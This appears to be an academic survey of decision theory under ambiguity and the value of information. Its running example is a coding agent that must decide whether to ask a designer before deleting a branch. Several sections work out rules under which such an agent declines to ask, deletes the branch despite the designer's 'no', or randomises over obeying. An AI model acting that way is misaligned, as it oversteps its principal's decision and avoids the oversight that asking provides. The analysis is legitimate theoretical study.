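His title refers to three properties that a theory might have: full freedom in the attitudes to ambiguity it can represent, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism, which means judging acts after an answer only by what can still happen. Expected utility theory has the last two because it gives up the first. A theory of ambiguity can have any two in full, and Siniscalchi keeps the freedom and consequentialism. His agent may therefore want one thing before an answer and another after it. The agent deals with this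 by choosing the best plan among those it will actually carry out, as the economist Robert Strotz advised in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time.

An agent that asks a question will then choose with more information, but also with its later preferences instead of its present ones. If it declines to ask, it acts on its present preferences, which has the same effect as a commitment. Siniscalchi draws an analogy with attitudes to risk. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2 may still dislike risk, because the gamble also has a higher average. Measuring an attitude to risk requires comparing options that differ only in how risky they are, and measuring an attitude to information likewise requires comparing options that differ only in information.

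That comparison requires an agent that can commit to any plan before it asks. Such an agent can commit to deleting regardless of the designer's answer, which is worth 0.4, the same as not asking. It can also choose plans that use the answer, so asking only adds to its options and can never have a negative value. Siniscalchi shows that this holds for any agent with complete and transitive preferences, however averse to ambiguity.

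In the branch example with q between 0.5 and 0.9, no plan can be worth more than 0.4 in the worst case, because the answer is noise when q = 0.5. The information is therefore worth nothing to this agent even if it can commit to a plan, and the whole loss of 0.2 comes from letting its later self decide.

Siniscalchi also gives a case where being unable to commit to a plan cancels the whole value of information. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. One bet pays 10 on red or yellow, and the other pays 10 on black. Without information the first bet is better, with a worst case of 3.33. Suppose the person can learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing a bet. The best plan is to take the first bet if it is yellow and the second if it is not. This plan wins on black or yellow, which has a known chance of two thirds, so it is worth 6.67. But once she learns that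 the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is at least one third and the chance of black might be zero, so she prefers the first bet. She therefore takes the first bet whatever she learns, her worst case is still 3.33, and she is indifferent to the information.

*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) shows that an agent can be said to foresee its later choices without being treated as several selves. The agent ranks whole decision trees at the start, including trees with some later options removed, and an observer can detect its foresight from its choices among them. Suppose the coding agent has three offers: delete or leave now, ask and then choose freely, or ask with the option of leaving removed. It values the first and third at 0.4 and the second at 0.2. If it disliked hearing from the designer, it would value the third offer below the first too.

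Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the appeal to commitment. They accept that a smoker can sensibly flush away the cigarettes, because the urge to smoke comes from the body and reflection can't remove it. But they argue that a person makes up a way of representing uncertainty to help with decisions, and can drop it if it leads somewhere they dislike. Siniscalchi agrees that it can be dropped, but thinks this supports his position. He argues that theorists should study the preferences people have after reflecting for as long as they like. In his view, if someone still wants to commit to black beforehand and still wants to bet on red after hearing "not yellow", the objection that these preferences conflict only restates a taste for dynamic consistency.

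That defence helps less with artificial agents, whose builders have to pick the preferences. Siniscalchi's argument shows that refusing to ask is coherent, but not that anyone should want an agent that refuses. When q can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, asking and obeying does 0.2 worse than deleting at once at the low end and 0.2 better at the high end. An agent that refuses to ask avoids the loss but gives up an equal gain. Someone who finds the two values equally plausible has no reason to prefer refusing except the worst-case rule itself.

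### Why the agent cannot simply ignore the answer

Most people first react to the two-urn bet by thinking that the agent should listen and then bet anyway. Bradley and Steele say that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it.

An agent with one prior can easily ignore an answer too unreliable to change its mind, because its updated probability still favors deletion. But if q is between 0.5 and 0.9, the worst-case agent's rule requires it to leave the branch after a "no". To ignore the answer, it would have to break that rule when it acts, and it knows in advance that it will follow the rule.

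Bradley and Steele explain this with the example of a two-person committee. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in urn Y. Good's theorem applies to each of them, so each would want to learn the urn's name if betting alone. But the committee goes by its most pessimistic member. If it learns that the urn is X, it will refuse the bet because of Mr White, and if it learns that the urn is Y, it will refuse because of Mrs Black. Both members foresee this, so both vote against learning the name.

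Odysseus faced the same problem. He would most like to sail past the sirens untied and stay on board, but he knows he will jump once he hears them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. It is well known in game theory that a player can be worse off with more information if the other players know they have it. The worst-case agent treats its later self as another player whose moves it can predict but not control.

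The reply works only if the agent cannot control what she does after hearing the answer. Some philosophers and economists think a rational agent can form a plan and stick to it, or can update in a way that keeps the plan attractive. If they are right, she can ignore the answer after all. Bradley and Steele accept that the agent foresees her later choices, and they blame the worst-case rule for her refusal.

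Das gives a different explanation for the tension between valuing free evidence and allowing imprecise credences, meaning beliefs that no single probability function can represent. He traces it to inquiries in which the agent's updating rule violates a weak reflection principle, one that ties what an agent believes now to what it expects to believe later. An agent with one prior satisfies a strong version of the principle, the averaging condition that Ramsey's argument needs. The agent at the urns, by contrast, has a probability of exactly 0.5 for black and is certain that it will soon have the range from 0 to 1.

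Siniscalchi treats an agent's later preferences as no less legitimate than its earlier ones, and the agent has to manage the conflict between them. Das thinks the conflict arises from how the agent revises its beliefs, and that a further norm governing choices over time can make it rational to gather the evidence and use it. On Das's view, refusing to ask would suggest that the agent lacks this norm. The choice between the two views depends on whether a rational agent has any reason, at the later time, to follow its earlier plan.

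### Disliking the answer itself

Siniscalchi's agent does not object to an answer that cannot affect what it does, but some people seem to. Li (2013), in *Preferences for Information and Ambiguity*, imagines two economics students waiting for job offers. Alice keeps checking the online forums where people post news of interviews, while Bob makes an effort to avoid them. Neither can act on the news, so standard theory predicts that they will be indifferent to it.

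Li models Bob by keeping a form of dynamic consistency and dropping reduction, the assumption that Sobel had pointed to. Without reduction, an agent can care about the stages in which it learns things, even when the overall odds are the same. It first values a bet after each possible piece of news, then values the prospect of facing those results. In Ellsberg's urn, with green balls in place of the black ones, a bet on "green or yellow" has a known chance of two thirds. Suppose the agent will first hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, the chance of green could be as low as 0, so the bet is worth 0. If it is yellow, the bet is worth 1, but the chance of yellow could also be 0. The news makes the agent consider green and yellow separately, when only their combined chance is known. Judged in stages by the worst-case rule, the bet therefore falls in value from two thirds to 0.

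Li calls the preference for judging a bet as a whole Event Complementarity, and proves that such an agent dislikes partial information if and only if it has this preference. Under the maxmin rule, dislike of partial information is closely linked to ambiguity aversion, but this is not true of every model of ambiguity. Agents with the "multiplier preferences" that some macroeconomists use, which penalize priors that differ from a reference prior, are indifferent to partial information. A more ambiguity-averse agent also does not necessarily dislike partial information more. An agent that dislikes partial information still prefers complete information to it, which fits the branch example, where an answer known to be perfectly reliable is worth 0.3.

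This kind of refusal is harder to defend than Siniscalchi's. Suppose the coding agent has already committed to deleting the branch, and q again lies between 0.5 and 0.9. For Siniscalchi's agent, the deletion is worth 0.4 whether or not the designer comments first. For Li's agent, it is worth 0.4 without a comment and about −0.09 with one, even though the agent deletes the branch either way. Li offers the model as a description of preferences that people might have, and it plausibly describes Bob. But if an agent exists to serve someone else, it is hard to count merely hearing from the designer as a loss.

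Li's most useful point for such agents is that ambiguity can last forever if it makes them unwilling to collect information. Critics of ambiguity models often say that ambiguity is temporary because people in a stable environment eventually learn the probabilities, but this assumes that people keep collecting information. The coding agent with a range of 0.5 to 0.9 could narrow that range by asking the designer about many branches and checking how the answers turned out. But it values each question, taken alone, at −0.2, so its ambiguity can persist.

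## The view that the agent should keep to its original plan

An agent that refuses to ask, for the reason Siniscalchi gives, is protecting itself from its own later choice. It predicts what it will choose later and takes that as given, which economists call sophisticated choice. The alternative is for the agent to settle on a plan in advance and carry it out even if its preferences have changed by then. Philosophers call such an agent resolute, and some, including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, think every rational agent is resolute.

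### Choosing a plan before the answer

A plan assigns an act to each possible answer. The branch example has four.

| Plan | After "yes" | After "no" | Value at reliability q | Worst case, q from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | delete | delete | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Obey | delete | leave | q − 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Do the opposite | leave | delete | 0.7 − q | −0.2 |
| Always leave | leave | leave | 0 | 0 |

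Asking only adds to the agent's options, because the first and last plans ignore the answer. Siniscalchi observed this of agents that can commit. The argument requires only that the agent rank the plans by one standard and then carry out the highest-ranked one. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, values information for a worst-case agent this way, as the highest worst-case payoff of any plan that can use the information.

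With q between 0.5 and 0.9, the best plan is to delete whatever the answer, so the question is worth 0 to a resolute agent and −0.2 to a sophisticated one. For any range that starts at 0.5 or above, the resolute agent values the question at the bottom of the range minus 0.7, or at 0 if that is negative, as would an agent with a single prior that put q at the bottom of the range. Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, uses a general version of this result: by the minimax theorem, the best worst-case plan is also the best plan under at least one prior in the set.

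However, this agent asks and then ignores a "no". If the designer is 0.9 reliable, they will say "no" 34% of the time, and in 79% of those cases they really want to keep the branch, but the agent deletes it anyway. Resoluteness removes the agent's reason to avoid the question, but the question is still worth exactly 0 to the agent, so it would have reason not to ask if asking took even a little of the designer's time.

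Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* extends the argument to choices between better and worse sources. Suppose one weather forecast is 90% reliable and another is 80% reliable. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the weaker forecast predicts rain will have it on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. She can get the same result from the better forecast by carrying the umbrella with probability 7/8 when it predicts rain and 1/8 when it predicts dry weather. But she can't use the weaker forecast to match the result of following the better one. Ye proves that any pattern of behaviour available with one source is also available with a more informative one. An agent that is certain to follow the plan it ranks best beforehand should therefore prefer the more informative of two free sources.

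This holds for most alternatives to expected utility theory and for agents that doubt their own updating. Neth's Ann, who will not look at a coin toss because she might then bet too much, can look safely if she binds herself to the one-dollar bet. It holds even where the possible bodies of evidence do not form a partition. In an example that Ye takes from Ahmed and Salow, a clock hand points to one of four positions, and a glance shows only that it is at its true position or one of the two next to it. If the hand is at 1, the person learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2, and comes to think the number is twice as likely to be even as odd. Wherever the hand is, her evidence favors the wrong answer, so she always loses if she bets on what she then believes. A resolute person can plan to bet against her evidence. Ye calculates that even someone who misreads what she saw a fifth of the time would expect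 to gain 20 cents by following this plan on a bet that wins 40 cents or loses 60.

### Updating so that the plan stays attractive

A resolute agent that deletes the branch after a "no" acts against its own updated preferences. Another approach is to change how the agent updates, so that it still prefers its plan when the answer arrives. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, proposed the first updating rules that do this for agents with Ellsberg's preferences. These rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, chosen so that the plan remains optimal.

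In the branch example, deleting after a "no" is at least as good as leaving only if the probability that the designer wants the deletion is at least one half, which requires q to be 0.7 or less. The agent therefore drops every reliability above 0.7. Its probability that the designer wants the deletion then ranges from 0.50 to 0.70, compared with 0.21 to 0.70 under full Bayesian updating. In the worst remaining case, deletion is worth 0, the same as leaving, so the agent can keep to its plan. Maximum-likelihood updating also discards priors, but the plan does not affect which ones.

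The priors that survive depend on what else the agent could have done. Suppose it can also archive the branch for a sure payoff of 0.5. Archiving is then the best plan, and it is still best under every prior after a "no", so the agent can keep the whole range up to 0.9. After the same "no", the agent therefore treats the designer as at most 0.7 reliable if it cannot archive, but possibly 0.9 reliable if it can. This makes its updated priors a misleading guide to its opinion of the designer. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, give algorithms that make the rules easy to apply, and they accept as a complication that updating depends on the available options or the earlier plan.

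Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020 for agents whose hypotheses cannot include the true world, keeps all the priors and adds something to each. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the update. Each prior μ comes with a weight λ and an offset b, and it values a payoff function f at λE_μ[f] + b. After an observation L, the pair changes as follows:

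(λμ, b) ↦ (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

L is 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and g is the payoff the agent's policy earns in each history. The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second adds to the offset what the policy would have earned in the histories that the observation ruled out.

Suppose the agent planned to delete after a "yes" but hears "no". If reliability is q, the "yes" cases, now ruled out, would have contributed q − 0.3 to its expected payoff.

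| After a "no" | Ordinary updating, value at q | Worst case | With the offset, value at q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.7 − q | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | q − 0.3 | 0.2 |

(These values are not divided by the chance of a "no", and the infra-Bayesian update's final rescaling does not change the ranking of the acts.) If q is high, the "no" is credible, but the agent would also have earned more after a "yes". The offset includes those earnings, so high values of q no longer count against deletion, and the agent deletes as planned.

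Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices in which it could not ask questions. In one test, the option with the higher reward sometimes carried a catastrophic loss. When 99% of worlds had this trap, a Bayesian agent that expected it in only 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior matched the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret (the reward it missed compared with the best policy) of 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

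In another of their tests, the agent's behavior comes closer to ignoring a "no". The agent knows that one option gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that an unknown and possibly hostile process can reset both probabilities at every step. The agent picks the second option every time, even if the first keeps giving more rewards. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because a hostile process could make the first option look good only until the agent switched. That reasoning does not apply to a designer who is merely careless.

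### Depending on answers that never came

All these methods give up consequentialism, since what the agent does depends partly on answers it did not get. Suppose two copies of the agent face the same branch. One starts work with the designer's "no" already in its notes, forms the range 0.21 to 0.70 from it, and leaves the branch alone. The other makes its plan, asks, hears the same "no", and deletes the branch as planned. The copies have the same evidence and options, and they act differently only because the second made its plan when a "yes" was still possible.

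Ye stays neutral on whether such an agent is rational. Critics such as Patrick Maher and Katie Steele object that resolute agents must sometimes choose what they do not prefer. Defenders reply that it is inconsistent to judge a plan best and then abandon it when the event it provided for happens. Lara Buchak connects the dispute to whether an agent is a series of momentary selves with separate interests or one whole extended over time.

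For a coding agent, stating the objection only in terms of the agent's earlier and later selves seems to me too simple, because a third party is involved.

The designer who says "no" cares what happens to this branch and gains nothing from what the agent would have earned after a "yes". The best reply is that the plan is a policy for many branches, and always deleting guarantees an average of 0.4 per branch however careless the designer is. But an agent that deals with many branches can learn q, which would remove the ambiguity that made the plan attractive.

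Keeping to a plan protects an agent against manipulation. In Cheng's example, a politician wants a voter to keep the status quo, and the voter would choose a new policy if she learned nothing more. With ordinary evidence, the politician can get her to choose the status quo at most three quarters of the time. But the politician can also arrange a test that identifies the truth perfectly and not disclose which result means what. A voter who updates every prior then can't tell what either result shows, and she chooses the status quo every time. Cheng proves that a voter who keeps to her original plan gives the politician no such advantage, provided both use the worst-case rule. A politician less averse to ambiguity than the voter can still gain in some cases.

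### Enlarging the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both consequentialism and consistency by restricting which sets of priors an agent may have. They require the set to be rectangular, which means it contains every prior formed by combining the chance of each answer from one prior in the set, the probabilities after a "yes" from a second and the probabilities after a "no" from a third. An agent with a rectangular set can update every prior after the answer, apply the worst-case rule and still prefer its original plan.

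The set in the branch example is not rectangular, because a single value of q fixes all three ingredients.

| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Chance deletion is wanted, after "yes" | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Chance deletion is wanted, after "no" | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Yan (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, notes that a fixed but unknown quantity generally has this effect, since the same value governs everything the agent might observe. To make the set rectangular, the agent must add priors that mix the columns. At one extreme, a prior takes the first two entries from q = 0.5 and the last from q = 0.9, and the overall chance that the designer wants the deletion is 0.45. At the other extreme the chance is 0.87, although the agent began with exactly 0.70.

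Under the enlarged set, deleting without asking has a worst case of −0.09, and asking and obeying has a worst case of 0.2. If the agent uses this set whether or not it asks, asking is now worth 0.2, so the agent asks and obeys. Most designers would prefer this behaviour to that of any agent that keeps its original set. But the agent had good evidence for only one number, the 0.70, and it now acts as though that number could be 0.45, which no designer with a single reliability could produce. Epstein and Schneider themselves conceded that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic".

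### When deciding after the answer does no harm

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, works out when an agent can avoid this drawback. He shows that applying the worst-case rule after each answer is equivalent to planning in advance with the enlarged, rectangular set. He then asks when the enlargement leaves the agent's original priors about the matter at stake unchanged.

In his example, a decision-maker must choose whether to approve a policy in one population after a study of another. The effect in the studied population is −2 or +2 with equal probability. The effect in the target population is within 1 of that, and the decision-maker believes that the target effect is zero on average. The study indicates the right sign with probability p. The loss from approving is minus the target effect, so approving whatever the study finds has an expected loss of 0 under every prior.

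Suppose the agent now evaluates the same rule after each result, with p = 0.9. After a discouraging result, the worst prior puts the possible effects at −3 and +3, and the expected loss is 2.4. After an encouraging result, the worst prior puts them at −1 and +1, and the expected loss is −0.8. The two losses average 0.8, or 2p − 1 in general. A better study therefore makes the same unconditional act look worse, although the act does not depend on the study. The calculation combines an effect of −3 from one prior with +1 from another, which violates the belief that the effect is zero on average.

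Lim proves that the enlargement is harmless exactly when the ambiguity is what he calls partially identified. This means that if states the data cannot tell apart are grouped together, all the priors give each group the same probability, and the distributions possible within one group do not depend on the distribution within another. The belief in a zero average breaks the second condition because it ties −3 to +3. Lim concludes that people should use the worst-case rule after seeing data only if their ambiguity has this form. When it does, Blackwell's ordering of sources also holds, so a free answer never has negative value.

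The theorem assumes that every prior gives the answers the same probabilities. The branch example fails this condition at the start, because the chance of a "yes" depends on q, but a small change makes it qualify. Suppose the agent knows that the designer is 0.9 reliable, but knows the harm from an unwanted deletion only to be between 1 and 3. The designer's answer gives no information about the harm, which is 3 under the worst prior after either answer. Deleting at once is worth −0.2 in the worst case, so an agent that didn't ask would leave the branch and get 0. Asking and obeying is worth 0.54. An agent can therefore be very unsure about the stakes and still value the question as a Bayesian would, because the trouble comes from ambiguity about what the answer means.

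### What the agent expects to learn

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict between ambiguity aversion and consistency rests on a mistake about plans. His example is an investor who knows that a new drug has a one-third chance of regular performance but knows nothing about how the rest divides between good and bad, as with Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument, applied to her, assumes that she will learn only whether the performance is bad. Hill replies that a plan covers the contingencies a person actually expects. If she thinks the company might also publish nothing, her present preferences can, without inconsistency, match those she would have after silence and differ from those she would have after "not bad". If she is certain that she will learn only whether the performance is bad, consistency requires a rectangular set of priors,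 and with such a set she would not have Ellsberg's preferences here.

Hill also lets an agent's priors depend on whether it has decided to ask. He compares this to insurance, where a buyer should use the probability of damage given that she is insured. He proves that information has non-negative value in every decision if and only if the set of priors after accepting it lies inside the set after declining it. In his example, the investor expects to learn whether performance is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. She always accepts if the offer adds to what she expects to learn, but may refuse if it replaces that. Suppose it does replace it, and she must choose between a bet that pays 10 million dollars on regular performance and one that pays the same on good performance. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the first bet is better, and it is worth 3.33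 million if she declines the offer and 1.33 million if she accepts. Hill concludes that ambiguity-averse people turn down information only when it displaces other information they expected, and so is not free.

The theorem fits the branch example better than this interpretation does. An agent that declines to ask has the single probability 0.70. If it decides to ask and combines the ranges it expects after each answer, its probabilities range from 0.45 to 0.87, which does not lie inside the first set. The question is again worth −0.2, yet the designer's answer displaces no other message. The agent loses only the precision of its own estimate, and it could avoid that only by settling on a single value for q when it decides to ask. Calling the loss an opportunity cost makes the refusal to ask consistent, but it does not show that the designer should accept it.

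### Whether training supplies the commitment

Ye notes that an agent can make itself resolute with a device that stops it from deliberating again after the evidence arrives. Training looks like such a device. It selects a policy, a rule that maps everything the agent has seen to an act, and it can score "ask, then delete after a 'no'" as a whole. The agent then follows that policy.

Ordinary training, however, rewards average performance. If some training episodes include careful designers and others careless ones, the mixture works like a single prior, and Good's theorem already ensures that a free answer does no harm. An agent that cannot tell the designers apart will learn to obey if their average reliability is above 0.7. Commitment matters only when training targets the worst case. Scoring whole episodes against the least favourable designer, with reliability between 0.5 and 0.9, favours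 always deleting. Picking the least favourable designer afresh at each step favours obeying a "no", which makes asking worth only 0.2, so the agent learns to delete without asking.

The commitment can also lapse after training. An agent that reasons at run time may apply the worst-case rule anew once the answer arrives, as a sophisticated chooser does. It may also revise its set of priors as records accumulate. In Yan's example, an agent starts with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the probability of a good state and then receives an encouraging signal that is 80% reliable. Updating every prior gives 0.63 to 0.90, under which a bet that wins or loses 1 has a worst case of 0.26, so the agent plans to take a sure 0.3 instead. If it then follows a sensible statistical procedure and rebuilds its range around the new estimate as 0.7 to 0.9, the bet's worst case is 0.4, and the agent breaks its plan by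 taking the bet.

Designers also react to what an agent does. If they notice that it deletes branches after a "no", they may stop answering carefully, which would lower q. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and others that agents that learn a value for each act can fail to find the best policy when the environment responds to the policy. Training against the worst designer could then make its own assumption come true, by producing an agent whose questions designers don't answer carefully.

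## The view that the worst-case rule is at fault

The agent that declines to ask about the branch has a set of priors, updates every one of them, and then judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set. Making the agent keep to a plan or enlarging its set of priors would leave this worst-case rule in place. Bradley and Steele blame the rule, so they keep the set of priors, full Bayesian updating and sophisticated choice, and look for a better decision rule.

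### A trilemma and a permissive rule

Bradley and Steele start from three claims that look plausible and cannot all be true:

1. Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
2. A rational agent can have incomplete preferences, which a set of priors represents. It may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them.
3. Every plausible decision theory for such agents sometimes allows them to pay to avoid free evidence.

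One response is to reject the second claim, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein would, but Bradley and Steele regard that as a last resort. Another is to say that evidence an agent would pay to avoid was never free, which makes the first claim empty. Bradley and Steele instead weaken the first claim, so that a theory may sometimes allow an agent to avoid free evidence but must never require it to. The worst-case rule violates even this weaker claim, since it requires an agent with q between 0.5 and 0.9 to decline the question.

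Their replacement rule, which philosophers call maximality, permits any option unless some other option has higher expected utility under every prior. A related rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one prior. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) traces E-admissibility to the philosopher Isaac Levi.

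Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are three or more options. Suppose the designer has said "no", so that the probability p that the deletion is wanted lies between 0.21 and 0.70. Suppose also that the agent could delete half the files on the branch, which is worth 0.45 if the designer wants the deletion and −0.55 if not. Maximality permits this, because deleting everything is worse at low p and leaving the branch is worse at high p. E-admissibility forbids it, because at each value of p one of the other two options is better. The difference disappears if the agent may toss a coin to choose between deleting everything and leaving the branch. The coin toss is worth p − 0.5 and the half-deletion p − 0.55, so the coin toss is better under every prior. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that the two rules coincide once mixtures are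 available. It also notes that under both rules a smaller set of priors leaves fewer permitted options, so learning about a designer can only narrow what the agent may do.

An agent with a permissive rule cannot predict which act it will pick later if the rule will permit several. Bradley and Steele therefore give asking a set of values under each prior, one for every course of action that the agent might permissibly follow later. Under a given prior, they count one option as worse than another only if its highest value is below the other's lowest.

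With q between 0.5 and 0.9, every prior favours deletion after a "yes". After a "no", deletion is worth between −0.59 and 0.4, depending on q, so the agent may delete or leave. If it asks, it may therefore end up deleting whatever the answer, which is worth 0.4, or obeying the answer, which is worth q − 0.3. Not asking is always worth 0.4, while asking and obeying is worth 0.2 at q = 0.5 and 0.6 at q = 0.9. Neither option is better under every prior, so the agent may ask or not.

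The general proof applies Good's theorem to one prior at a time:

- By Good's theorem, an agent with only that prior does at least as well by asking and then taking the act it favours after each answer.
- Each of those acts is best under at least one prior in the set, so no other act can beat it under all of them, and the permissive rule allows it.
- The values that this prior assigns to asking therefore include one at least as high as the value of not asking.

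Not asking is never strictly better than asking under any prior, so the permissive rule always permits asking. The same argument works for E-admissibility. It assumes that the agent will also use the permissive rule later, and the guarantee fails if the agent expects to switch to the worst-case rule after a "no".

Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule can do better. An agent that decides with a set of priors must give up either the independence axiom or the assumption that it can rank any two options. Giving up independence leads to the cases Wakker described, where the agent strictly prefers ignorance, while giving up the ranking assumption leads only to cases where ignorance is allowed.

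### Whether permission is enough

That result is more useful for judging whether an agent is rational than for building one. A deployed agent has to choose an action, and the permissive rule does not determine which one.

The rule also lets an agent give up a lot to avoid information. The two-urn bet is worth 1 to an agent that does not learn the urn's name, yet the rule allows it to give up any amount below 1.5 to avoid learning. In the branch example, the agent may give up as much as 0.2 to avoid the question. Under every prior, giving up 0.15 to avoid asking and then deleting the branch is worth 0.25, while asking and then deleting whatever the answer is worth 0.4. The rule allows the worse course because it compares only the acts available now, and the agent cannot count on deleting after a "no".

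In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) makes much the same objection to all permissive rules that Soares made to the worst-case rule. In his example, a person's probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. She knows that someone will offer her two bets in quick succession and that she will learn nothing in between. Bet A loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 if it does not. Bet B wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 if it does not. Taking both earns 5 dollars for certain. But bet A is worth taking on its own only if rain is less than 60% likely, and bet B only if rain is more than 40% likely, so a permissive rule lets her turn down both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do that.

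The charge is hard to answer because the obvious repairs have problems of their own. An agent could bet by the midpoint of its range, for instance, but then it would have exact betting odds again, and it was given a range because the evidence did not support exact numbers. Levi accepted that a rational agent may reject both bets, since he saw no obligation to use the same prior for both decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that agents with sets of priors can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

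A builder can avoid much of this by adding instructions for the cases the rule leaves open. One instruction is to ask whenever the rule allows it, which it always does when the question is free. Another is to do what the designer says whenever the rule allows it. When q ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, an agent with both instructions asks and obeys. When q ranges only from 0.5 to 0.6, every prior still favours deletion after a "no", so the agent overrides the designer.

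This seems a better agent than the one that refuses to ask, but most of the improvement comes from the added instructions. They also need revising once asking lowers the agent's payoff, because the first instruction would have the agent give up as much as 0.2 for a question that is worth that much only at q = 0.9.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret usually gives a definite recommendation. A plan's regret under a given prior is how far it falls short of the plan that would be best if that prior were correct. The agent chooses the plan whose largest regret across the priors is smallest.

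| Plan | Value at q = 0.5 | Value at q = 0.9 | Regret at q = 0.5 | Regret at q = 0.9 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Obey | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Even mixture of the two | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under minimax regret, the even mixture is best. The agent asks, deletes after a "yes", and after a "no" tosses a fair coin to decide whether to delete anyway. If the range for q is 0.6 to 0.9, the agent overrides a "no" only a third of the time. The worst-case rule uses only the value columns, where always deleting has the highest minimum. Minimax regret also includes the 0.2 that the agent gives up by ignoring a reliable designer.

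Savage recommended minimax regret because a worst-case agent may ignore even "extensive" information, an objection that Sadler (2012) recounts in *Minimax and the Value of Information*. Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw, because there are relevant experiments that a regret minimizer would never pay for. Sadler finds the flaw milder for regret, because one can always devise an experiment that a regret minimizer would pay for, whereas in some problems no experiment has value to a worst-case agent. There are also relevant experiments that a Bayesian would never pay for.

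The contrast also appears in medical and policy choices. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies cases in which even unlimited data might not show which treatment is better. In these cases, the worst-case rule often selects policies that ignore the data, while every minimax regret policy randomizes for at least some data.

A coin toss is an odd response to a designer who has just said "no", especially if the deletion is permanent. Another difficulty is the rule's choice of benchmark. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) measures regret state by state, against the best payoff available to someone who knew the true state. Someone who knew what the designer wanted would get 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.7 whatever q is. Every plan's regret is then 0.7 minus its value, so the plan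 with the smallest worst-case regret is the one with the highest worst-case value, which is to always delete. The regret minimizer obeys some of the time only if its benchmark is someone who knows how reliable the designer is but not what the designer wants.

An option's regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose the agent cannot toss coins, so that always deleting and obeying tie with a worst regret of 0.2. Now suppose it can also wipe the branch and its backups, which is worth 1.5 if the designer wants the branch gone and −5 if not. At q = 0.9, wiping after a "yes" and leaving after a "no" is worth 0.795. This raises the worst regret of always deleting to 0.395, while that of obeying stays at 0.2, so the agent now obeys. The new option changes the agent's choice even though the agent will not use it. Wiping after a "yes" has a regret of 0.625 at q = 0.5.

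In decisions that unfold over time, it is unclear whether the menu should include plans that earlier choices have ruled out. In Halpern and Leung's example, a student with an exam in two days can keep putting off studying until tomorrow if she compares her plans only with those still open to her, but not if she also counts the lost ones. They prove that counting lost plans prevents such preference reversals when the agent learns nothing new, though reversals may still occur when it does. Their earlier paper, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), finds that sophisticated choice does not settle which menu to use either.

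The branch example has such a reversal. Before asking, the regret minimizer plans to delete with probability 0.5 if the answer is "no". After hearing "no", it compares a loss of up to 0.59 from deleting wrongly with a loss of up to 0.4 from leaving wrongly, and lowers the probability to 0.40. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, show that evaluating regret before seeing the data and evaluating it afterward give different results in general, and that randomizing can be optimal in both cases.

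An agent that foresees this change still asks, because its worst regret is 0.12 if it asks and 0.2 if it does not. But suppose q lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the agent cannot tell which way to read the answer. Its best plan in advance is to delete whatever the answer, with a worst regret of 0.1. After either answer, however, it would want to delete with probability only 0.75, which raises the worst regret to 0.20. If it foresees this, it declines to ask. Minimax regret therefore makes refusals to ask rarer in the branch example but does not rule them out.

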